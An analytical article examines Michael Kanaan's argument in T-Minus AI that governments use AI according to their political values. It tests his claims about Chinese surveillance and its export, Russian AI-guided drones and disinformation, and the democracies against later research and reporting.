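# Michael Kanaan on US–China AI rivalry as a contest of values

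## Michael Kanaan and the argument of T-Minus AI

Michael Kanaan is a US Air Force officer who became the service's first chairperson for artificial intelligence (AI). In *T-Minus AI* (2020), a popular book about the technology's history and politics, and in interviews around its release, Kanaan argued that governments use AI according to their political values. If he is right, it matters a great deal which government leads in AI, because other countries buy the leader's systems, pick up its habits and end up living with some of its values. Kanaan based this values argument on the cases of China, Russia and the democracies, chiefly the United States.

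Kanaan came to AI from military intelligence. "I'm not a computer scientist," he said in *The Language of AI with Michael Kanaan* (2020), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence. His first job after the Air Force Academy was at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, where he was in charge of a mission that flew a hyperspectral sensor over the Middle East. Such a sensor records hundreds of bands of colour, compared with the three the human eye sees, so from the air, it can distinguish some materials, including explosives. CSIS's *Book Talk*, a notice from the Washington think tank that hosted him in August 2020, gives the mission's value as $75 million.

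People were the bottleneck. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Michael Kanaan*, an episode of the podcast 12 Geniuses, Kanaan recalled that only about sixteen people flew the plane, moved the camera and did the analysis in near real time, sometimes with seconds or minutes to warn a convoy. He says the mission took 37 tonnes of explosive material off the battlefield and was credited with saving 2,500 lives, and that it left him wondering how much sooner they could have told someone. Around 2011, software was getting good at recognising objects in pictures, and he saw that it suited this work.

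In 2015 and 2016 Kanaan headed target development for Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He was also a founding member of Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that worked with Google and other companies to improve object recognition in military drones. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed him about the book, calls the project controversial. At the Pentagon he became co-chair of AI for the Air Force and helped write its AI strategy. He listed the strategy's five principles in a 2019 episode of Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government*. Four concern barriers to entry, data, access to algorithms, and training, and the last is an open conversation about the ethical, moral and legal uses of AI. From January 2020 he was director of operations at the Air Force's AI Accelerator with MIT. According to AI Magazine's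 *Michael Kanaan*, the projects there ranged from swarms of drones for humanitarian missions to weather estimates for places without a ground station.

Kanaan spent most of a decade helping one of the governments he compares to search the ground from the air and develop targets, so he is hardly a neutral observer. This work also means that he does not regard surveillance technology as wrong in itself. He objects to what China uses it for, and to the fact that no one there has the power to stop it.

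Most of Kanaan's recorded views on the subject date from 2020 and 2021. By April 2024 he was a major and deputy chief information officer at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Downtown Publications' *Michael Kanaan* (2024), a profile from the Michigan town where he grew up. In the profile, he says that he wants AI to align with "democratic values and ideals" and worries that people will struggle to tell what is real from deepfakes, which are convincing fake images and videos made with AI. He does not mention China there. His argument about values therefore predates the public release of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is unclear how he would revise it now.

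### The book and its readers

BenBella Books published *T-Minus AI* on 25 August 2020. Going by the table of contents, which the Czech book database Obálky knih reproduces, about a third of it is international politics. Part 1, "The Evolution of Intelligence", runs from the Big Bang to early computing and ends with a chapter on consciousness. Part 2 is a primer on modern AI, with chapters on games, data, imitations of the brain, bias, and robots. Part 3, "The Sovereign State of AI", holds the five chapters that matter here:

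- Chapter 12, "Moments That Awaken Nations" (18 pages)
- Chapter 13, "China's Expanding Sphere" (20 pages)
- Chapter 14, "Russian Disruption" (10 pages)
- Chapter 15, "Democratic Ideals in an AI World" (24 pages)
- Chapter 16, "A Computer's Conclusion" (6 pages)

T-Minus AI devotes twice as much space to China as to Russia, and more to the democracies than to either. Chapter 15 covers policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Canada.

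Reviewers liked the book. GCN (2020), a news outlet for people who work with government technology, recommended it to lay readers as "a very good place to start". Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, called it a cool-headed guide and admired its analysis of China. He also noted that Kanaan had left cyber warfare out of his account of Russia, and wanted more on AI's effect on jobs. In Grounded Curiosity, Jacob Choi, an Australian Army officer who works on AI, gave a shrewder reason for reading the book, which was that the American defence community would also read it and be influenced by its ideas.

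Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, drew a somewhat different lesson from *T-Minus AI*. In his endorsement, he calls for a formal international agreement on AI with binding commitments, which differs from calling for democracies to lead. The three reviewers, who wrote for readers in defence, diplomacy and government, largely accepted the book's geopolitics without question, and none set out to test its argument about values.

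### Putin, Sputnik and the board games

*T-Minus AI* opens with Kanaan in the back of a car. He had landed in Washington before dawn on 1 September 2017, on an overnight flight from San Francisco, two hours before a Pentagon briefing about commitments from two Silicon Valley AI companies. His general texted him, "See Putin comments re AI." Vladimir Putin had just told a televised symposium that AI was the future of all humankind and that it brought colossal opportunities but also threats that were hard to predict. He then added: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." On the car radio, a newsreader was describing Florence, a three-mile-wide asteroid passing about four million miles from Earth that morning. Kanaan thought the asteroid was a perfect metaphor, and told the driver to go straight to the Pentagon.

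Kanaan took Putin's remark as a message to other statesmen. China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 only weeks earlier, and Kanaan thought Putin was letting everyone know that Russia understood what the plan meant. Kanaan agreed with the remark itself ("he's right"). He also credited Putin with the final push that made governments and companies around the world take AI seriously. That claim is hard to check, and it sounds a little too neat, given that China's plan came first.

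The scene also mixes two distinct ideas. Putin was making a claim about power, namely that whoever leads in AI will rule. Kanaan's argument about values also needs it to be true that the world would turn out differently depending on which country led. A reader could agree with Putin and still think that any leading country would behave in much the same way.

Kanaan goes back sixty years to explain why Americans should already have been alarmed. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a metal sphere the size of a beach ball that passed over the American mainland as it orbited. The launch gave rise to the phrase "Sputnik moment", which Reimagining the Future's *Artificial Intelligence And The Pursuit Of Global Power* (2021), a reader's post about the book, defines as an event that makes a nation suddenly realise it must work urgently to catch up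 with a competitor or overtake it.

Kanaan told VentureBeat that people's real fear about Sputnik was the rocket that launched it, which could also strike a country that had believed itself out of reach. He called the rocket "the first iteration of a functional ICBM" (intercontinental ballistic missile). People usually tell the Sputnik story as one about space, so when he says that AI today resembles Sputnik, he means that it is a military threat that most people have mistaken for a feat of engineering.

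He had been drawing the parallel for at least a year before the book, though he kept the word "race" out of its title. He compared the AI race to the space race at an Air Force ball in Texas, according to a photo caption by Sherwood (2019) in *Future of the Air Force and Goodfellow*. What he admires most in the Sputnik story is the American response. Speaking to Accenture Federal Services in 2019, he singled out the National Defense Education Act of 1958. By his account, the government began through the act to prize engineering in schools that had been teaching home economics.

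Kanaan argues that China and Russia have already had their Sputnik moments, when machines won at board games central to each country's culture. China's was the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Russia's was the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

In his book *AI Superpowers*, the entrepreneur and AI expert Kai-Fu Lee also describes an AlphaGo match as China's Sputnik moment, though he means a later match, against a teenaged Chinese player. Kanaan's claim about Russia is weaker. He concedes that Deep Blue worked by brute force and was arguably not machine learning, and twenty years passed between Kasparov's defeat and Putin's remark, a long delay if the defeat was what awakened Russia.

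In 2020, Kanaan asked of the United States "why nothing has woken us up", since he thought more than a few events should have. He also doubted that America always rises to a challenge, saying it had done so only three or four times, too few to make a pattern. He wanted the country to act without needing a shock. He repeatedly proposed education, especially for children, so that the public could at least discuss AI in a common language.

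### The values argument

Most of the AI that Kanaan describes is machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data and predicts from them without a person writing out each rule. He compares it to a hammer or an electrical outlet, which people can use well or do damage with even if they have no idea how to make one. The rest of his argument builds on that comparison. Kanaan does not number his claims, so the list below is a reconstruction from the book and the interviews.

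1. **The danger lies in how people use AI, not in the machine.** In the book, as GCN quotes it, Kanaan denies that there is any "unavoidable endgame" in which AI wreaks havoc on humanity. What concerns him is human beings and the uses they choose. He gave 12 Geniuses the example of deepfakes: the techniques that produce them, he said, are also the best at detecting breast cancer in mammograms. As for machines taking over, he "highly" doubted in late 2020 that they would ever get that far.

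2. **A government's political foundations predict its uses of AI.** To work out what a country will do with the technology, Kanaan told VentureBeat, look at "the political foundations, the party's goals, and the culture itself".

3. **Data and use make systems better.** More data improves a system, people use a better system more, and their use yields more data. Kanaan called this data feedback loop a "virtuous cycle" in the same interview, and drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it. Digital authoritarianism, meaning a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population, "works well" in practice. The loop also makes accomplices of customers, since anyone who uses a system helps to make it more accurate.

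4. **Exported technology carries the exporter's practices with it.** In the one passage of the book that he set in italics, which VentureBeat reproduces, Kanaan compares China's sale of 5G mobile networks to the Stamp Act, the British tax that made American colonists print most documents on paper from London. A country that depends on a foreign platform, he thinks, loses some of its freedom to decide how to live. He was worried in particular, he told 12 Geniuses, that Chinese loans and equipment come with an acceptance of repressive technology.

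5. **So democracies must lead if their norms are to prevail.** Norms are shared expectations about which uses of a technology are acceptable, whether or not anyone has written them into law. "Separately and together", Kanaan writes in a passage that GCN quotes, democracies must see to it that AI protects the rights of their citizens, against foreign uses as well as domestic ones. On 12 Geniuses he put rough numbers on the stakes. Repressive technologies will exist whatever anyone does, but he hoped to hold them to about 20% of the world market and feared a future in which they had 60%.

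Kanaan's argument depends on the claim about exports to extend beyond China. If a country could buy Chinese cameras and go on governing itself exactly as before, China's use of AI would still be a calamity for many people in China, but its lead in the technology would not threaten anyone else's values. The Stamp Act comparison does not settle the matter, because Parliament imposed the tax on the colonists, whereas a government agrees to buy a 5G network. Kanaan would presumably reply that a poor country with no other offer has not chosen very freely. He said he could understand taking such a loan "when you don't have an alternative".

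The claim about political foundations has to hold for democracies as well as autocracies, and Kanaan is more guarded about democracies than the publisher's summary of his book suggests. He told VentureBeat that American companies owe a duty to their shareholders, which makes ethical principles difficult to practise. He mostly claims that democracies are accountable, a modest standard that a democracy can still fail to meet. In his view, they make mistakes but at least try to fix them, and they have to answer to the public.

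Kanaan, thinking of China, also recognized what he called a dilemma. If more data makes better systems, a government that takes whatever data it likes has an advantage over one that must respect privacy, and a foreign customer who only wants a system that works may well prefer to buy from the first. He said that people on every AI project wish they had one more data set, and that this wish leads to a slippery slope.

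## China: state planning, data and surveillance

Kanaan's argument depends more on China than on any other country. If political values determine how a government uses AI, the effect should be clearest in a one-party state that has a national plan for the technology and sells it abroad.

Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that the "Chinese communist party does bad with AI" and that Chinese citizens do not, but he does not always keep to this distinction. Later in the same conversation he said that views of human dignity are "wildly different between these two cultures", and his method for predicting a country's use of AI includes its culture as well as its politics. The distinction matters because, if the Party is the cause, a different government in Beijing might use the same cameras quite differently. Attributing the problem to culture is a claim about a sixth of humanity, and Kanaan offers much less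 evidence for it.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Kanaan (2020) describes these goals early in his book, in stronger terms than the State Council used. The table compares his account with DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy.

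| Year | Kanaan's account | DigiChina's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Match the highest levels of AI in the US or anywhere else | Be "in step with globally advanced levels" |
| 2025 | Take a verifiable lead over all countries in core AI technologies, including voice and visual recognition | Bring "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level |
| 2030 | Lead all countries in all aspects of AI, as "the sole leader" | Reach world-leading levels and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" |

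Kanaan's version of the 2020 goal is close to the State Council's. For 2025, the State Council referred to "some technologies", but Kanaan describes a lead over everyone in the core ones. His example is odd, because the State Council believed in 2017 that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition. For 2030, he turns a primary centre, which could have rivals, into a sole leader. The State Council was also frank about what China lacked, including original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

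Another passage of the plan supports Kanaan's argument better than the targets do. The State Council expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. It also listed privacy violations among AI's risks and planned to use AI in hospitals, farms and factories. Still, few democratic governments would present monitoring the public's psychology as a benefit in a national strategy. On this point, what China's government wanted from AI was predictable from the country's political foundations.

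### Data and the Party

Kanaan's data feedback loop should run faster in a country where people do nearly everything by phone and the state can see the resulting data. *Hitting the books*, an extract from the China chapter published by the technology site Engadget, uses Tencent's WeChat as the main example. More than a billion people use the app for messages, shopping, banking and medical records. Shops take payment by phone, so even offline purchases leave a record.

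The Party has two ways to reach those records. First, large companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, must have internal Party committees, which Kanaan says can obtain and influence their strategies, research and data. Second, the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law and the 2017 National Intelligence Law oblige companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence. Kanaan concludes that a company cannot protect anything the government demands.

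Huawei, the telecommunications company that sells much of China's surveillance equipment abroad, has said that it would "definitely say no" to a demand for user data. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, contrasts that promise with a 2015 security law that requires companies to hand over source code or encryption keys on request. Kanaan's claim that the government has the power to take data is well supported, but he tends not to separate it from the questions of how often the government does so and whether the data then reach the people who build AI. He told 12 Geniuses that a person who puts a bunny face on a TikTok video is training an algorithm whose results go back to the Party for use against minorities. He called this "a gnarly argument" to have to make, then said it was correct without giving any evidence.

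Xuexi Qiangguo, an app the Party's publicity arm released in early 2019, is a cruder tool. Users register with their real names and earn points by reading articles about Xi Jinping and taking quizzes on Party doctrine. Officials told the Party's 90 million members to download it. Kanaan writes that some people spent hours a day on it because employers and colleagues expected a certain score. The app needs hardly any AI because it relies on a points counter and workers' anxiety about their scores.

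The loop also has a weakness. The interviewer from VentureBeat asked Kanaan why face recognition would be any good if its purpose is to subjugate people, since the police would not much care whether it identified the right person. Kanaan conceded that an algorithm from one Chinese city would do badly in a new place unless someone retrained it, but said that practice at running AI on a large scale, with the cloud systems, sensors and cameras it needs, does carry over. That claim is more modest and more believable than "more data wins". Repression can also spoil the data. People who know that the state reads their messages stop writing what they think, so software that learns from those messages will be worst at predicting discontent, which is what the government most wants to predict.

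### Cameras, scores and Xinjiang

Kanaan writes that China had more than 200 million government-monitored cameras by 2018 and would have over 400 million by 2021, "almost one for every three Chinese citizens". For 1.4 billion people, 400 million cameras is one for every 3.5. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that the United States had nearly as many cameras per person as China in 2018, with one for every 4.6 people compared with one for every 4.1 in China.

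Neither the number of cameras nor the hardware distinguishes China from the United States. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the video surveillance trade publication IPVM points out that Americans could buy online the same model of face-recognition camera that the Chinese company Hikvision had installed in Xinjiang. Kanaan makes a better point about who is watching and what they may do next. In China, local governments and the police use cameras to build profiles of ordinary people, and billboards beside pedestrian crossings display the names and photographs of jaywalkers. He allows that many Chinese people may think this a fair exchange, but says they "have no say in the matter anyway".

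Kanaan's forecast about China's social credit system has not come true. He expected a unified, AI-powered system to cover the whole population by 2022 and to calculate each citizen's "social trustworthiness" from phone records, purchases and conduct, including offences such as arguing with one's spouse and walking a pet without a leash. No such national score exists. China has a collection of blacklists, company ratings and local schemes, a few of which award points to residents. Some of the penalties he described are real. People who ignore a court judgment can be barred from buying plane tickets, for example, but this requires a list of names and very little AI. Dev Lewis was already separating "myth from reality" on the subject in a chapter of Nesta's *The AI Powered State* (2020), published the same year as Kanaan's book. The new guidelines that the Party and the State Council issued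 for the system in March 2025 also do not include a single score for citizens.

Xinjiang had a scoring system much closer to the one Kanaan feared. Most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live in this north-western region. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) reported that administrators there sorted residents into high, medium and low risk, often on a 100-point scale. They deducted points for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55 years old, or just for being Uyghur. Kanaan's case is strongest here, because officials had chosen to treat ethnicity as a sign of danger, and greater accuracy would not have made the system less harsh.

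American companies helped to build China's surveillance system. Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019, and Fortune describes American technology as the foundation on which Chinese companies later built. The United States sold China a good deal of equipment, but Chinese policing did not become more like American policing, which is awkward for Kanaan's claim that exported technology carries the exporter's practices with it.

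Since 2020 the authorities have added new uses. *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense*, Yeung's CNN story about a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in late 2025, describes systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), human reviewers at agencies and companies once did most of the censoring, but by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users and AI was taking over. Carnegie gives the example of a message that never reached the sender's colleague. Another user tried the same phrase and confirmed that the system had blocked it automatically.

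### Does repression improve the technology?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested something close to Kanaan's loop in *AI-tocracy*. They asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials suppress unrest, and whether buying it for that purpose improves the technology. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and matched these by place and date with police contracts for facial recognition, and with the software that the winning firms later registered.

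Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Because they buy it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison between places would make it look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore used weather, which affects how likely protests are but which police can't control. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places where police had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police departments with more of the technology also hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Feldstein had noted a few years earlier that automating surveillance appeals to rulers because it makes them less dependent on security forces who might turn on them.

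The firms gained too. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect on commercial software, so having the government as a customer does not explain all of the commercial gain. Police data may well be part of the reason, as Kanaan would expect, although a contract also brings money and experience.

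The study's data on unrest come from news reports, and a police force that is good at stopping protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also do not credit AI with most of China's political stability, or repression with most of its AI innovation. Within those limits, the study supports Kanaan on facial recognition. It adds that repression can help pay for research, a point he only touches on.

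### Selling surveillance abroad

Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that Chinese companies supplied surveillance technology to 63 countries, 36 of which had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. Both numbers and much of the surrounding wording match Feldstein's 2019 index, which is very probably his source.

Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, worked with volunteers to search news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He recorded whether each government used AI in city-wide "safe city" networks, facial recognition, or software that helps police predict and investigate crime. At least 75 governments used one or more of these. Huawei alone had supplied at least 50 countries, while Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, had supplied 14. American firms, led by IBM, had supplied 32 countries,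 about half as many as Chinese firms had. Kanaan said of China's position that "no country, no company comes close", but Feldstein had said this only about Huawei in comparison with other companies.

Feldstein also found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Kanaan did not mention this in the interview. His claim is about how governments use AI, so the figures do not refute it. Feldstein's index records only whether a country has the technology, so a country with one modest project counts the same as China. Feldstein also agrees that autocracies are more prone to abuse the technology.

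IPVM found that Feldstein had counted some ordinary cameras as AI, including simple models from 2009, and had missed a great many sales by Hikvision, which by then offered AI cameras almost everywhere. He corrected several entries in response. The figure of 63 countries is therefore best read as a count of well-documented projects, and Chinese AI cameras had almost certainly spread further.

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, offers a better test of whether exports spread the exporter's way of governing. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) started from Feldstein's sources, searched thousands more, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had made 250 of them, slightly more than the United States' 215, but their customers differed. The average autocracy or weak democracy had made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while the average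 strong democracy had made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States.

China's other high-technology exports, such as robots, did not go disproportionately to autocracies. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. When mature democracies bought it, the economists found no decline in the quality of their elections.

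A government that means to crush its opponents might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year without either causing the other, so the cameras may not have done the damage. The result for mature democracies suggests that the buyer's own institutions matter a great deal. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kanaan's, which is that Chinese equipment helps governments that already want to repress people. There is little sign that it makes other governments repressive.

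Chinese companies sometimes export surveillance practices along with the equipment. Feldstein cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials spy on political opponents. Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the video surveillance there, and Uganda later bought a similar system for $126 million. Loans can also influence which supplier a country chooses. Mauritius took long-term Chinese financing that required it to hire Chinese firms, and then chose Huawei.

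Kanaan went further and said that China was withholding $5 billion that Kenya needed for a railway until Kenya accepted more Chinese AI tools. If true, that would be outright coercion. Feldstein found no sign of such pressure in Thailand, where an official told him that China "doesn't give AI—Thais have to ask".

Thailand also weakens Kanaan's comparison of Chinese 5G with the Stamp Act, which works only if the buyer has no alternative. Thai officials told Feldstein that they deliberately avoid relying on any one power, and he found that repressive governments rarely buy from a single source. Saudi Arabia was working with Huawei on safe cities while buying mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and face-recognition cameras from NEC. The comparison fits a poor country with only one lender much better than a rich autocracy with a choice of sellers. There may now be more poor countries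 with only one lender. The DFRLab (2026), a research group that studies digital politics, calls the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, a central channel for China's dealings with developing countries, increasingly on AI.

### China against its own targets

The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030, or about $150 billion at the time. Meta-Guide, a website on AI, puts it at 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. This is the easiest of the goals to meet, because the total depends heavily on which companies one counts as core.

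China has met the 2025 technology goal as the State Council wrote it, since some of its technologies, including surveillance, lead the world, but not as Kanaan described it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated that Chinese generative models (those that produce text or images) were three to six months behind American ones. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the American leaders. China could become the "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but it looks unlikely to become the "sole leader" by then.

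The data feedback loop does not explain this ranking very well. If the ranking depended on a government's freedom to take data, China should be ahead in language models too. These models learn largely from public text, and a shortage of advanced chips limits their developers more than a shortage of citizens' records. The State Council listed chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, and American export controls have since made them harder for China to get. Open-weight models also break the loop that worried Kanaan, because customers who run them on their own computers send no data back to the developer.

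Beijing has meanwhile put more emphasis on using AI widely. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the State Council set a target in 2025 of spreading AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy within five years, and one of its six priorities was improving the government's capacity to govern. Kong and Li (2026) report in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* that the recommendations for the next five-year plan make this "AI+" programme official policy. A country can deploy AI widely with models that are a few months old, so China could lead in surveillance without having the most advanced models.

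Kanaan writes as if the Party directed all of this, which is only partly true of the best-known companies. Triolo and Goodrich point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and CNAS's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) also dates private companies' efforts to before the state's support. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. Under the plan itself, officials were to leave choices of technology to companies. The state has been much more important to facial recognition, where it is a major customer, though only 1,095 of the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms that Beraja and colleagues identified had won a contract from the police or another public security body. Those 1,095 averaged more than 25 contracts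 each.

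## Russia: weapons and disinformation

Kanaan does not think Russia can lead in AI. According to Diplomatic Courier, he blames the country's weak economy, industry and technology. Russia has nothing like China's 5G networks to sell abroad, so he expects it to use AI against stronger countries through weapons and propaganda. "Russia is going to use it to always level the playing field," he told VentureBeat, comparing the country to Ivan Drago, the Soviet boxer in *Rocky IV*.

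### Kanaan's reasons

Kanaan said that Russia lacks some of the West's natural advantages, such as warm-water ports and natural resources. His point about ports is old and fair, but Russia is one of the world's largest producers of oil, gas and metals. A shortage of chips, investors and programmers would have been a better example.

He also said that Russian weapons do not follow the same laws of armed conflict, and that Russia is not in NATO. Russia is a party to the Geneva Conventions, which bind it whether or not it belongs to NATO. Kanaan's claim is more defensible if he means that Russia is less likely to obey them and that no one inside the country can force it to.

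Russia also earns a great deal from arms sales, and Kanaan worries about buyers who care little how they use the weapons and, unlike the American, Canadian and British governments, have no public to answer to. His worry about Chinese surveillance exports is similar, but has been borne out more so far. Russia's arms exports have shrunk since 2020, partly because its own army needs the weapons.

Kanaan's last reason is Russian military doctrine. He could not understand why so few people know that Russia openly treats propaganda and political interference as part of national defence. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study from a Helsinki centre that advises EU and NATO countries, largely supports his claim about Russia. Russian strategists use the term "information confrontation" for a conflict that continues in peacetime and includes psychological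 operations, intelligence and electronic warfare.

### Russia's standing in AI

Specialists held much the same view of Russia. In Brookings' *Weapons of the weak* (2018), Alina Polyakova argued that the gap between Russia's ambitions and its capacity would push it towards a few selected weapons and cheap, high-impact methods such as disinformation. A few weeks after Kanaan's book came out, Margarita Konaev, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a conference that Russia trailed the United States and China on every measure of AI and that its military was leading the effort to catch up, according to AFCEA's *AI Looms Large in Race for Global Superiority* (2020). She added that Russian forces are quick to try things out in real operations and learn their limits there, an observation that has probably held up well.

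Russia is still well behind in AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) finds that Russian developers adapt open-weight models from abroad, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than competing to build the most advanced ones. The government plans to raise the country's AI computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, a speed that a single American supercomputer reached in 2022.

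Russia's experience also gives little support to the idea of a data feedback loop. Russian law requires telecommunications companies and social networks to store users' data for three years and give the FSB, the domestic security service, access to it. Hanhijärvi considers such data important for training Russian models, but it has not made up for the country's lack of hardware, talent and investment.

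### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Kanaan was cautious about AI weapons. He complained that people use "automation" and "AI" interchangeably, when the two only overlap. Armies have had automated weapons for decades. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed follows a fixed rule, while a drone trained on thousands of pictures to recognize tanks uses machine learning. He did not know whether AI would make weapons better, and said that in most cases AI was more like "illuminating a pattern you didn't see" than automating a strike.

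In the same interview, he said that a decent programmer with a shop-bought drone could easily build something like the killer robots in the short film *Slaughterbots*. That guess has held up better. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed Russia's Molniya drone in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. The first model reportedly cost about $300. According to CSIS, an operator locks on to a target, and the drone's computer then follows the moving shape in the camera image without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor. If Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link, the drone still hits the target.

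In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each. Meanwhile Kronshtadt, a company that had been promising intelligent swarms since 2021, was heading for bankruptcy.

A person still chooses the Molniya's target, but the V2U, a small attack drone, can apparently choose its own. It carries an American Nvidia computer and runs widely available object-recognition software. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, but none in those recovered in October and November. A drone without a modem or any other radio link can't receive orders, so no one can call it off. The missing modems are good evidence that the later drones work alone, but little evidence of how well they distinguish soldiers from civilians.

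CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and struck. V2Us still had modems around that time, so an operator may have been involved. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes a clearer case from 6 July 2026, when a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Dubow thinks this may be the first time Russia used a drone that left both the targeting and the detonation to AI.

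Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She also relays analysts' warnings that Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, this is an example of Kanaan's data feedback loop, with a battlefield supplying the data. Much of the evidence about these drones comes from Ukrainians, who have reasons to stress the danger but also have access to the wreckage.

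Among the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in the wreckage of Russian drones, American companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory hardware. Russia obtained these parts despite sanctions and without adopting American rules for using them, which complicates Kanaan's claim that exported technology carries the exporter's practices with it.

### Propaganda and its effects

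Kanaan expected text generators to give propaganda a much wider reach. He said programs such as OpenAI's GPT already made only small mistakes that most readers would not notice. He was right about how propaganda would be produced. Hanhijärvi describes how one Russian network, CopyCop, used AI to invent journalists for hundreds of fake news sites, and another, Matryoshka, made videos of fake experts. Both relied on publicly available AI tools, many of them Western, because Russia has few resources for building its own.

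Russian operators think AI is useful. In *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, Wallner, Copeland and Giustozzi (2025) studied how Russian-linked online channels discuss it. These discussions show what the operators hope to achieve, which may be very different from their actual results. Hanhijärvi, drawing partly on the RUSI paper, calls Russian operations active but often amateurish, uncoordinated and unevenly funded.

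NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based partly on US intelligence assessments, that Russia was using AI-generated disinformation in a new campaign before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In October, deepfakes of celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) cites two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees who blamed a Russian campaign. These reports are evidence that Russia made and spread the material, but they do not show that it changed anyone's vote or kept anyone from voting.

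The limited evidence on reach suggests that the effect is usually small. Hanhijärvi, whose data end in September 2025, found that most of Russia's AI-assisted campaigns failed to attract many real readers. She still thinks their volume and aggression have "considerable potential" to influence societies, but this is a forecast. Leaked documents show that Russian operators count Western media coverage as a measure of success, so alarmed reporting about a campaign that few people saw can help its operators.

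The Pravda network, a group of more than 200 fake news sites, publishes thousands of articles a day. Few people would want to read them, and they may be meant mainly for machines. Chatbots and Wikipedia articles have cited the sites, so someone who would never visit one could still pick up its claims from a chatbot. No one has shown how often this happens or whether people believe the answers.

Kanaan refused to say how far Russian propaganda had affected American elections. "Ultimately, I make no calls on this," he told VentureBeat, and advised people to read Russia's policy instead. This was prudent, but it is in tension with the point he called most important, which he took from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She said that people who can no longer believe anything lose the capacity to act, think and judge, and that "with such a people you can then do what you please." On this view,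 Russian propaganda can succeed just by making people distrust everything, even if it persuades no one that a particular story is true.

Arendt was talking mainly about governments that lie to their own people. A dictator can do as he pleases with subjects who believe nothing. A foreign government that confuses American voters has no such power over them and can only hope that they quarrel or give up on politics. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, also sees a different aim. Its *Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* argues that Russia's success abroad depends on the West accepting Russia's version of reality. People who believed nothing would not accept that version either.

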